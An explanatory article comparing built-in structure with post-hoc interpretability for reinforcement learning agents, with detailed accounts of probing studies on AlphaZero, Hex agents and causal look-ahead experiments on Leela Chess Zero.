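# Interpreting trained agents after the fact, compared with building structure in

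## Two ways to make a learned agent understandable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment and selects an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. Training changes the policy so as to raise the total reward the agent can expect. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes that total as the value of a state s under a policy π:

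V_π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over the ways events may unfold from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In chess, the observation is the position, the action is a move, and the only reward may come at the end of the game. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that sets insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes and earns reward while their blood sugar stays in a healthy range.

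In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Training sets its weights, often millions of them, but nobody writes down the rules those weights encode. An engineer can print every weight and still not know why the agent made a particular move. Rudin and colleagues call such policies "essentially impossible to understand or trust", which is a serious concern when a policy sets insulin doses.

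Researchers try to make learned agents understandable in two main ways. Some put a structural prior into the agent before training, meaning a part or constraint that people can follow, such as a search procedure, a model of the world or a layer of named concepts. Others use post-hoc interpretability. They train an unstructured agent, whose decisions come from a general network without an explicit planner or named parts, and then work out how it decides. *TREX* (2026) likewise divides explainable reinforcement learning into "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" methods. Between these two approaches, some researchers alter the training algorithm so that it produces explanations as the agent learns.

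### How an agent selects an action

A policy network takes an observation and returns a probability for each available action. Given a chess position, it might put 60% on one move, 25% on another and small probabilities on the rest. The network computes these in a single pass, and its design doesn't require it to simulate what happens next.

An explicit planner does run such a simulation. It needs a model of the environment that gives the state and reward following each action. Programmers can supply the model, as with the rules of chess, or the agent can learn it. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search with neural networks, defines planning as the simulation of experience with a model. It distinguishes planning at decision time from planning in the background, where simulated experience only adds to the training data. This distinction matters for interpretability because an agent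 that planned only during training may end up as an ordinary policy network, with no plan to inspect when it acts.

The best-known decision-time planner in games is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a tree of states connected by actions, repeating four steps that *Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2020) lists as selection, expansion, roll-out and backup. Selection starts at the current position and follows moves that have scored well or that the search has rarely tried. Expansion adds a new position where that path leaves the tree. A roll-out plays on from there to estimate who is winning. Backup carries the estimate back to the top, updating the visit count and average value of every move along the path. After many repetitions, the program favours the move with the most visits. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, the roll-out is replaced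 by a neural network that supplies a value for the new position and probabilities that direct the search towards promising moves.

Anyone can inspect the search tree to list the lines that the search examined and see how often it returned to each. But a neural network produced the values and probabilities that shaped the tree, and the tree doesn't explain how the network arrived at them.

An agent with no search procedure might still plan, and this possibility is central to the dispute. The agent could represent future steps in its activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) and use them to choose its current action. Such an agent is an implicit planner, and its use of information about future moves is look-ahead. If training produces implicit planners, the absence of a planner in the design is weak evidence that the agent doesn't plan.

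### The case for building structure in

*Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) surveys about ten years of work on structural priors. It defines structure as knowledge of how a problem, or its solution, breaks into parts that people can analyse separately. It names four aims for using structure: sample efficiency (learning from fewer trials), generalization to new tasks, interpretability and safety. It sorts the methods into seven patterns and illustrates each with a taxi agent that collects and delivers passengers on a city grid.

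| Pattern | Where the structure goes | Taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | A simpler stand-in for part of the problem | The state shrinks to the taxi's cell, the destination and whether a passenger is aboard |
| Augmentation | An extra input beside the original ones | Time of day or day of the week |
| Auxiliary optimization | The training objective | Extra reward for waiting where passengers are common |
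| Auxiliary model | A model that generates experience | A learned model of traffic for planning routes |
| Portfolio | A store of reusable policies | Separate policies for districts or hours |
| Environment generation | The series of training tasks | An empty grid first, traffic later |
| Explicitly designed | The network's architecture | Separate parts for finding passengers and planning routes |

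World models belong to the auxiliary-model pattern, and attention mechanisms and convolutional layers belong to the explicitly designed one. Convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch, appear in many ordinary game-playing networks, so being "unstructured" is always a matter of degree.

The survey finds that explicitly designed architectures lean most towards interpretability, since people can take their components apart and simulate them one at a time. But this finding reflects what researchers pursued. The survey does not measure whether anyone understood a structured agent better than a plain one, and Mohan and colleagues decline to give a formal metric of interpretability because any such metric may be subjective. The survey has even less evidence on safety, with no safety entries for augmentation, portfolios or environment generation in its tables of methods.

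In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against relying on explanations of opaque prediction models in courts and hospitals. By an "explanation" she means a second model that imitates the opaque one. A perfect imitation would equal the original and make it unnecessary, she reasons, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the opaque model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

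Rudin's stronger objection is that even an imitation with nearly identical outputs may compute them differently. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and claimed that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. She also shows heat maps of the image regions that influenced a classifier. For the same photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

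Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Models that people could read exposed errors in the data and led to much larger gains. This is good evidence for her claim when the data are tables of meaningful variables, but it applies poorly to an agent that learns from raw images or millions of board positions.

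Her point about imitation applies directly to surrogate policies, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as readable models that researchers train to copy an opaque policy. Someone who measures or alters a network's own activations is not building a copy, so the 90% argument does not apply in that form. The COMPAS argument still applies, because a pattern in the activations can closely track an agent's behaviour without helping to produce it.

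### The case for analysing the network afterwards

One argument against building structure in is that it can hurt performance. Rudin and colleagues, who favour interpretable models, wrote in 2021 that they knew of no general, well-performing interpretable method for deep reinforcement learning. One approach they found interesting expresses policies in a readable programming language, but it performed slightly worse than the neural networks it was meant to explain, and it worked only for deterministic policies and symbolic inputs. They left open whether the method was at fault or the task had no simple rule-based policy that plays well.

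A designer can fix the form of a component but has much less control over what training puts in it. A unit labelled "king in danger" may also carry other information that later layers have learned to use. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, searches with a learned model, and the states in that model need not correspond to positions on a board. Attention maps also reveal less about an agent's reasoning than they seem to. Rudin's husky and flute pictures were attention maps, and she objected that knowing where a network attends does not reveal what it does with that information. Her objection applies to attention built into an agent as much as to heat maps made afterwards.

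Finally, building in structure may be unnecessary. If researchers can find out how an ordinary trained network decides, there is no need to give up performance for readability. Analysis after training also works on agents that already exist. But this argument depends on evidence that such analysis succeeds, and on how much understanding the situation requires, which is far less for a chess programmer curious about a strange move than for a hospital.

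### The tools

A probe is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a rook is under attack. If the probe succeeds on positions outside its training set, the activations contain that information in a form a simple model can extract, but the rest of the network does not necessarily use it.

Ablation removes a component and measures what the agent loses. The crudest form sets an activation to zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also lists replacing it with an average, random values, or values sampled from other inputs.

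Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

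A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations, or subtract from them, to change behaviour. They often compute it by taking the average activations on inputs that have some feature and subtracting the average on inputs that lack it. If adding or subtracting the vector makes the agent behave as though the feature were present or absent, the direction has causal influence, at least at the strength the researchers chose.

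All of these interventions can push the network into a condition that doesn't occur in normal use, and the analyst may then mistake the resulting abnormal behaviour for a finding. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or the method of corrupting an input can change the conclusion, and gives tentative evidence that some methods do produce abnormal behaviour. Its experiments covered language models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they suggest that game-playing agents could have the same problems but don't show that they do.

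Experimenters often report the size of an effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of a move. A fall of 1.5 in log odds multiplies the odds by about 0.22, which lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 18%, but from 99% only to about 96%. A large effect in log odds therefore may not change which move the agent plays.

### What "we understand this agent" can mean

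People who say that they understand an agent may be making any of four claims.

1. An observer can read a property from the agent.
2. That property causes the agent's behaviour.
3. An observer can predict the agent's behaviour in new situations.
4. An observer can rule out bad behaviour.

In the taxi example, suppose the network has no route planner. A probe that recovers the coming route from the activations supports the first claim. To support the second, researchers have to change the represented route and see the taxi turn somewhere else. To support the third, they have to predict what the taxi will do before it moves, and test the prediction on streets or road closures that they didn't use in the analysis. The fourth would be a justified statement that the taxi will never enter a pedestrian street, whichever roads are closed.

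Each claim would let someone do more with the agent than the one before, but the claims are not strictly cumulative. Someone can predict what an agent will do without knowing the causes. A good imitation of the taxi could predict its turns but be wrong about why it makes them, which is the same problem as with COMPAS. A causal result on a few hundred chosen examples also doesn't show how often the same mechanism operates elsewhere. Built-in structure has to meet the same standard, so a unit labelled "road closed" supports even the first claim only if the label is accurate.

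The largest gap is between the third claim and the fourth. If an agent passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and that bound covers only situations drawn from the same range as the trials. Assurance means justified confidence about untested situations too. To get it by analyzing the network, researchers would have to show that no other mechanism takes over when conditions change, which is much harder than finding the mechanism that usually operates.

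## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

The best-known evidence that an observer can read human concepts from a trained agent comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Researchers had already found units that matched human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks had learned from data that people produced, often with categories that people chose. If human chess concepts also appear in AlphaZero's activations, training on the task can be enough to produce them without anyone building them in.

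In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network without its tree search. On its own, the network is close to an unstructured agent, but the search shaped what it learned. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move in the self-play games it trained on, and training pushed the network's move probabilities towards the results of the search.

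### How the probes worked

The network receives the current position and the seven before it, and passes them through 20 blocks of layers. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations in all. Two smaller parts, the policy head and the value head, turn the last block's activations into move probabilities and a prediction of the game's result.

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote separate scoring rules for features such as material, mobility and king safety. They wrote another 116 themselves, covering forks, pins, open files and pawn structure. The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. For each concept,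 they trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others.

For a concept with a continuous value, the probe predicts

g(z) = w·z + b

where z is the list of activations from one block, w is an equally long list of weights and b is a constant. Training picks the w and b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

Here cₙ is the concept's true value in position n, N is the number of training positions, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The λ term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function turns w·z + b into a probability.

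The score on the test positions is

r² = 1 − Σ (cₙ − g(zₙ))² / Σ (cₙ − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always answers with the average scores 0. McGrath and colleagues rescaled the accuracy of yes-or-no probes in the same spirit, so that guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

They trained a separate probe for every concept at every block, and repeated this at many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in its million training steps. They call the resulting chart for each concept a "what-when-where plot" because it shows the concept, when in training it becomes readable, and in which block.

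### What the probes found

The most striking success was in predicting Stockfish's total score, a single number that combines all of its scoring rules. After ten blocks, r² exceeded 0.75 from 64,000 training steps onwards, so the probe accounted for more than three quarters of the variation. Early in training it accounted for very little and began to improve substantially only after 16,000 steps.

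Another concept is whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were the opponent's turn. Probes predicted this well, and their accuracy rose with each block of the network. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead, so the search doesn't do all of this calculation. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the calculation to choose moves. Researchers who later trained a probe for future moves in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, faced the same problem.

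The probes predicted other concepts poorly. One is the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop, which chess players care about because such pawns get in the bishop's way. Predictions of this concept were poor even at the best block and checkpoint. For a few concepts, the probes scored near zero at every block and checkpoint. Pawn concepts made up a disproportionate share of the failures, which may be due more to the probes than to AlphaZero. There are more pawns than any other type of piece, so a probe that can use only a few activations is at a disadvantage.

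By contrast, probes of the trained network predicted Stockfish's score for threats best at an early block and much less well at later ones. Later blocks may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't extract. Either way, a researcher who examined only the last block would have missed it.

The probes' errors also had a pattern. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the most extreme 0.05% of errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's prospects higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore a pending capture because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so information about pending captures is useful in its network. Twelve positions are a small sample,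 but McGrath and colleagues report that this was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they tried.

They also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. With piece counts as the only inputs, the fitted weights settled close to the conventional piece values after 128,000 training steps. With six Stockfish concepts as inputs, material started to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Because this analysis doesn't use the network's activations, it has the same weakness as ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS.

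### Unnamed factors and opening moves

A probe can detect only the concepts researchers choose to test. McGrath and colleagues therefore also applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which uses no chess labels. It approximates the 256 activations on each square as a weighted sum of recurring patterns, or factors, with no negative weights. Researchers display a factor's weights on the board and try to work out what the factor responds to.

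There were 720 factors to interpret, 36 in each of 20 blocks. One factor in the third block appeared to count the opposing pieces that could move to each square. Others traced diagonal moves, which in the first block extended no more than three squares. That limit fits the network's design, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so a bishop's full range takes several blocks to compute. Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained, which is a serious gap because those blocks are closest to the choice of a move.

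McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's opening play with that of humans, using behaviour instead of activations. They measured how widely players spread their choice of first move, using entropy, which ranges from 0 bits when one move is certain to 4.32 bits when all twenty moves are equally likely. In the 135 recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly all of which open with the king's pawn, human play had an entropy of 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players had risen to 1.87 bits. AlphaZero instead started from an even spread and narrowed it to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, depending on the training run. Most of its opening knowledge appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, around the time when many concepts became readable.

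Kramnik, the former world champion who co-wrote the study, independently reviewed 100 games from each of several matches between checkpoints before seeing the other results. He thought that the 16,000-step version misjudged material and that the 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step one mainly because it handled king safety better. The regressions also show AlphaZero learning about material before king safety.

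Even so, a list of encoded concepts leaves much of an agent's play unexplained. McGrath and colleagues got similar what-when-where plots from a second training run, but AlphaZero's preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, varied between runs. Two of four runs gave the Berlin Defence about 90% probability, and the other two gave the older move 3…a6 more than 85%. Chess theory rates the two replies as roughly equal.

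### Why a good probe may still mislead

A probe with 16,384 inputs and 100,000 examples could learn a concept by itself. A flexible probe, such as a second neural network, might learn to detect forks from the positions of the pieces alone, and its success would then not be evidence about the network under study. McGrath and colleagues kept their probes linear and sparse to reduce this risk, and compared them with baselines. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, describes these baselines most clearly.

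One baseline trains the probe on the raw board. Some concepts, including the number of pieces each side has, are easy to read there, so a high score for them isn't evidence of learning. A second baseline uses the activations of a network with random weights, because even an untrained network expands the board into many more numbers, which can make a concept easier to extract. A third replaces the concept's values with random ones to check that the probe can't fit arbitrary values, and its score was zero at every block. For many of the concepts, the raw board and the untrained network both gave low scores, so training must have changed what a linear probe could read.

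The network can't create information about a position, since the board already contains all of it. A higher r² means the network has put that information into a more accessible form.

None of these baselines deals with correlation between concepts. An exposed king often has several enemy pieces near it, so a probe for king safety might actually measure the number of attackers. Testing on new positions doesn't reveal the mistake if the same correlation holds in them. Changing one concept while keeping the others fixed would help separate them, but this is often impossible in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from an attacking piece, where moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers could edit the activations instead, with the usual risk of abnormal behaviour. McGrath and colleagues did neither, and they state that their probes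 measure correlation and "not causation in any forms". This distinction mattered in a Sokoban agent, where directions found by probes later proved to have less causal effect than single channels of the network.

A low score is ambiguous too. Suppose one channel marks a capturable queen on whatever square it stands. A sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest, even though the network encodes the concept perfectly. There is also no r² threshold above which a concept counts as represented. And when the concept is Stockfish's evaluation of a position, a low score may only mean that two strong programs evaluate the position differently.

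### What behavioural tests add

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex players learn standard patterns. In the simplest, the bridge, two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other to connect the pieces.

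For each of nine such patterns, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards and trained probes to detect the pattern. They also ran a control task, adapting a procedure that Hewitt and Liang had proposed for language models. They moved every cell to a new location according to a fixed random scheme, kept the original labels, and trained new probes on the network's activations for these scrambled boards, which contain the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. Selectivity is the probes' accuracy on the original boards minus their accuracy on the scrambled ones. It measures the part of the accuracy that the probe's own learning can't easily explain. Probes easily detected two patterns known as ladders, but selectivity was low, perhaps because ladders run along the edge of the board and can take only a few forms.

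For the behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per pattern on which the agent would win if it completed the pattern and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. Although it was a strong player, it did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. It still wasted a move on a dead cell in 25% of those tests, and the probes for these concepts were also weaker. The researchers suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid such moves when they don't change who wins.

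Lovering and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 21 checkpoints. The agent's play started to improve before the probe results did, and play with tree search improved before the policy network's own choices did. They conclude that the search seems to discover the concepts, and that the network picks them up as it learns to imitate the search. If they are right, some of the concepts researchers find in AlphaZero's network are there because its designers built in a planner for it to learn from.

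The behavioural tests show that the agent can do what a concept requires, but they don't connect that ability to the activations the probe reads. Lovering and colleagues didn't check whether the agent blundered on the same boards where the probe failed, and they didn't alter the activations. They also point out that an agent could pass all the connection tests by following one general rule, which is to interrupt any chain that is about to win for the opponent.

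### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People had already written down all of these concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked and to teach them to grandmasters.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. A gap of that size means that the stronger version should score about 68% against the weaker, so these positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late. In each position they ran the tree search and compared the line it chose with lines that it had examined and rated lower. They then looked for a sparse, non-zero vector v:

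minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ denotes the activations at step t of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ denotes the activations at the same step of an inferior line. A vector that meets the condition points towards something more strongly present at every step of the chosen line. If the inequality is reversed, the vector points towards something the chosen line avoids.

Schut and colleagues first checked the method on concepts that already had names. In the last layer before the policy and value heads, the inequalities held for 99% of unseen cases when the concept was the presence of a type of piece, and for 76% when it was one of Stockfish's scores. They also shifted the network's activations towards the vectors for known strategic themes, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes. This is causal evidence, which McGrath and colleagues lacked. Because the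 themes were already known, it supports the method in general but not any particular new concept.

The search for new concepts produced many candidates, and two filters removed most of them. One tested whether a concept could be taught. As the student, Schut and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero whose preferred move matched the teacher's less than 20% of the time. They trained it to match the teacher's move probabilities in positions that exemplified the concept, then tested it on other such positions. A concept passed only if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

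The novelty filter used the activations that AlphaZero's network produced for 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. For each set, Schut and colleagues computed the main directions in which the activations varied. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing the filter doesn't prove that no human has had the idea, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their examples, such as a bishop move that provokes a weakening pawn advance, are familiar from human play.

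The participants were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table gives the scores without names, as Schut and colleagues do. The last column is calculated from the number of puzzles at each stage, which was 12 or 16.

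| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But the study compared the players only with their own earlier scores on a different set of puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. No comparison group studied other positions, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from a better general sense of what AlphaZero tends to play. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write that the results "suggest" an improvement, replacing the preprint's "show".

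The concepts remain hard to state. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. The journal version describes the concept as, roughly, dynamic manoeuvres that span the whole board, and notes that any such label oversimplifies. A grandmaster might learn to find these moves even if no one can say what the vector represents.

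This work also depended on AlphaZero's built-in planner at almost every stage. Schut and colleagues used the search tree to find the better and worse lines that defined each concept, and to choose the example positions. The grandmasters learned by reading lines from AlphaZero's search. Schut and colleagues call using both the network and the search "crucial". An agent with only a policy network would have no rejected lines to compare and no calculations to show a student, unless researchers added a search.

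## Causal tests for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

An agent with only a policy network has no search tree to show whether it uses future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero's activations, and altered those activations to test whether the network's choice of move depended on them.

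Leela normally plays with Monte Carlo tree search, but Jenner and colleagues studied its policy network without the search. A bot that plays this way, using a slightly smaller network, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The network learned from the results of tree searches run with an earlier version of Leela, so the experiments test whether a network can learn look-ahead from a search and then use it without one.

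### The network and the puzzles

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A transformer processes a list of items and passes information between them in every layer. In Leela the items are the 64 squares of the board, where a language model would have fragments of words. Each square has its own 768 activations. To score a move, the network uses only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target. Leela's designers built in this layout, and Jenner and colleagues used it to decide where to look. If the squares of the present move hold information about that move, the squares of future moves might hold information about those moves.

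They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a record of the best play for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the "third move" is the solver's second. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave no more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves.
- The large network gave at least 50% to every one of them.
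- The weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

The first condition removes puzzles that simple pattern recognition can solve. The second removes puzzles the network fails, because there is no reason to expect it to represent the winning line in those. The third makes the reply nearly forced, so there is a definite third move to look for. Only 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met all three conditions.

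In one of them, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Judged by material alone, the knight move loses a piece.

Activation patching needs a second input to patch from. In an online post about the project, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner reports that using a randomly chosen puzzle made many parts of the network seem important. The group instead wanted a small change to the board that spoils the winning move for a reason that isn't obvious. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the boards on which the large network's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's log odds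 for it fell by no more than 0.2. After discarding boards that made the solver's position much better, they picked the remaining board that changed the weak network's probabilities least.

Jenner and colleagues used changes that only the strong network responds to, so that the test would target what it does better than the weak one. In the example puzzle, they altered h6, which is on the file the rook needs for checkmate. If they had instead put a black pawn where it attacked g6, the weak network would have responded too, and patching would have highlighted whatever Leela uses to detect simple attacks.

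### Patching the third move's square

In their first experiment, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original board and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the right move, and repeated this for every square and layer.

As expected, the altered square had the largest effect in the early layers, because the two boards differ nowhere else. Also as expected, the first move's target square had the largest effect in the late layers, where the network reads off the move's score. Unexpectedly, the third move's target square became unusually important in the middle layers. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough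 to take a move from 50% to about 37%. This is a demanding comparison, because the strongest competing square was chosen after the results were known.

In the example, the most important square was h6 in an early layer, h4 in a middle layer and g6 in a late one. No piece moves to h4 until the third move, yet disturbing the activations there made the network less likely to play the first move.

The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

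### Attention head L12H12

If the choice of the first move depends on information at h4, that information has to reach g6. In a transformer, attention heads carry it. Each head has a table of weights that sets how much information each square receives from every square, including itself. With 64 squares, the table has 4,096 entries. Leela has 24 heads in each layer, or 360 in total.

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, and head L12H12, in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. The attention weight with which the first move's target square takes information from the third move's target square was often large in this head. In 29.8% of the puzzles, it was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. In the example, g6 takes information from h4. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one, though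 everything happens within a single pass through the network.

They then set this one entry to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, which is a remarkably large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention entries. General disruption is unlikely to explain it, because zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. Still, the log odds fell this much in only a minority of the puzzles, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

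A further experiment looked for evidence that the network computes what the third move achieves. Some heads have weights that follow the moves of one type of piece, and Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting the tables by hand. In the heads that matched the piece making the third move, they blocked information leaving that move's target square, except to the square the piece came from. In the example, this would mean blocking information from h4 to every square except d4 in all the rook heads. The network could still represent the rook's arrival on h4 but would have trouble computing what the rook attacks from there. The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while the same intervention in heads for other pieces, or at a random square, made little difference. This experiment used puzzles whose solutions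 continue past the third move, so the example only illustrates the method.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching shows that the third move's target holds important information, but not that the information identifies the move. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe. A linear probe takes one list of activations at a time, whereas theirs is bilinear, which means that it combines the activations of two squares. They copied this form from the way L12H12 computes its weights:

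Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here t₁ is the first move's target square and t₃ is the third move's. The vector h_y holds the 768 activations on square y after a chosen layer, and h_t₁ holds those on t₁. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned bias. The probe takes the dot product of the two reduced vectors to get a score for square y. A softmax turns the scores of all 64 squares into probabilities. A second probe of the same form takes the predicted target and finds the square the piece comes from.

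In the example, the first probe receives g6, which is available from the network's own output, and scores every square as a possible destination for the third move. The correct answer is h4. Given h4, the second probe should pick d4.

After layer 12, the first probe found the right target in 92% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues held back for testing. The same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights found it in 15%. A random guess would be right less than 2% of the time, so the layout of the pieces accounts for a little of the probe's success, but most of it depends on what Leela learned.

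On its own, the 92% result is a correlation, like those from the AlphaZero probes, but the patching experiments show that the network's choice depends on what is stored on the square where the probe finds the move. Patching replaces everything on that square, not only what the probe reads, so the two methods don't test exactly the same information. The evidence still supports a causal claim about this agent, and researchers reached it without building a planner into the network.

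### How far the result extends

These percentages all describe puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected because look-ahead was likely to matter and the network had solved them. They set the selection thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on interpretability results. But according to Jenner's post, the group first tried a broader set of tactical puzzles and got noisy and often small effects. The results became cleaner once they dropped the easy puzzles. Look-ahead may therefore contribute much less in ordinary positions.

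The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that has just moved there. Jenner and colleagues found that the effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%. For L12H12, zeroing the other 4,095 entries did more damage than zeroing the single one, the reverse of the earlier result, so the head may do something different in those positions.

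The experiments follow a single line of play in each puzzle, so Jenner and colleagues use the term "look-ahead" rather than "search". Search would require the network to compare several lines. Jenner points out in a post that a network could instead examine one promising line and play some safe move if that line looked bad.

The experiments also do not recover the network's algorithm. Jenner had expected that finding signs of look-ahead would go along with understanding how the network works, but he writes in the post that it was "surprisingly easy" to find decent evidence of look-ahead without that understanding. This matters for anyone who hopes to analyze a trained network instead of building in an explicit planner. After several months of work on Leela, the group could say that future moves affect its choices in certain puzzles, but not how it picks those moves or when it ignores them.

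A more basic objection is that none of this requires calculation. A commenter on Jenner's post suggested that Leela may have learned patterns that span several moves. For example, it could have learned from its training games that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece controls g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. A network that matched this pattern would also need to check whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would harm its performance too.

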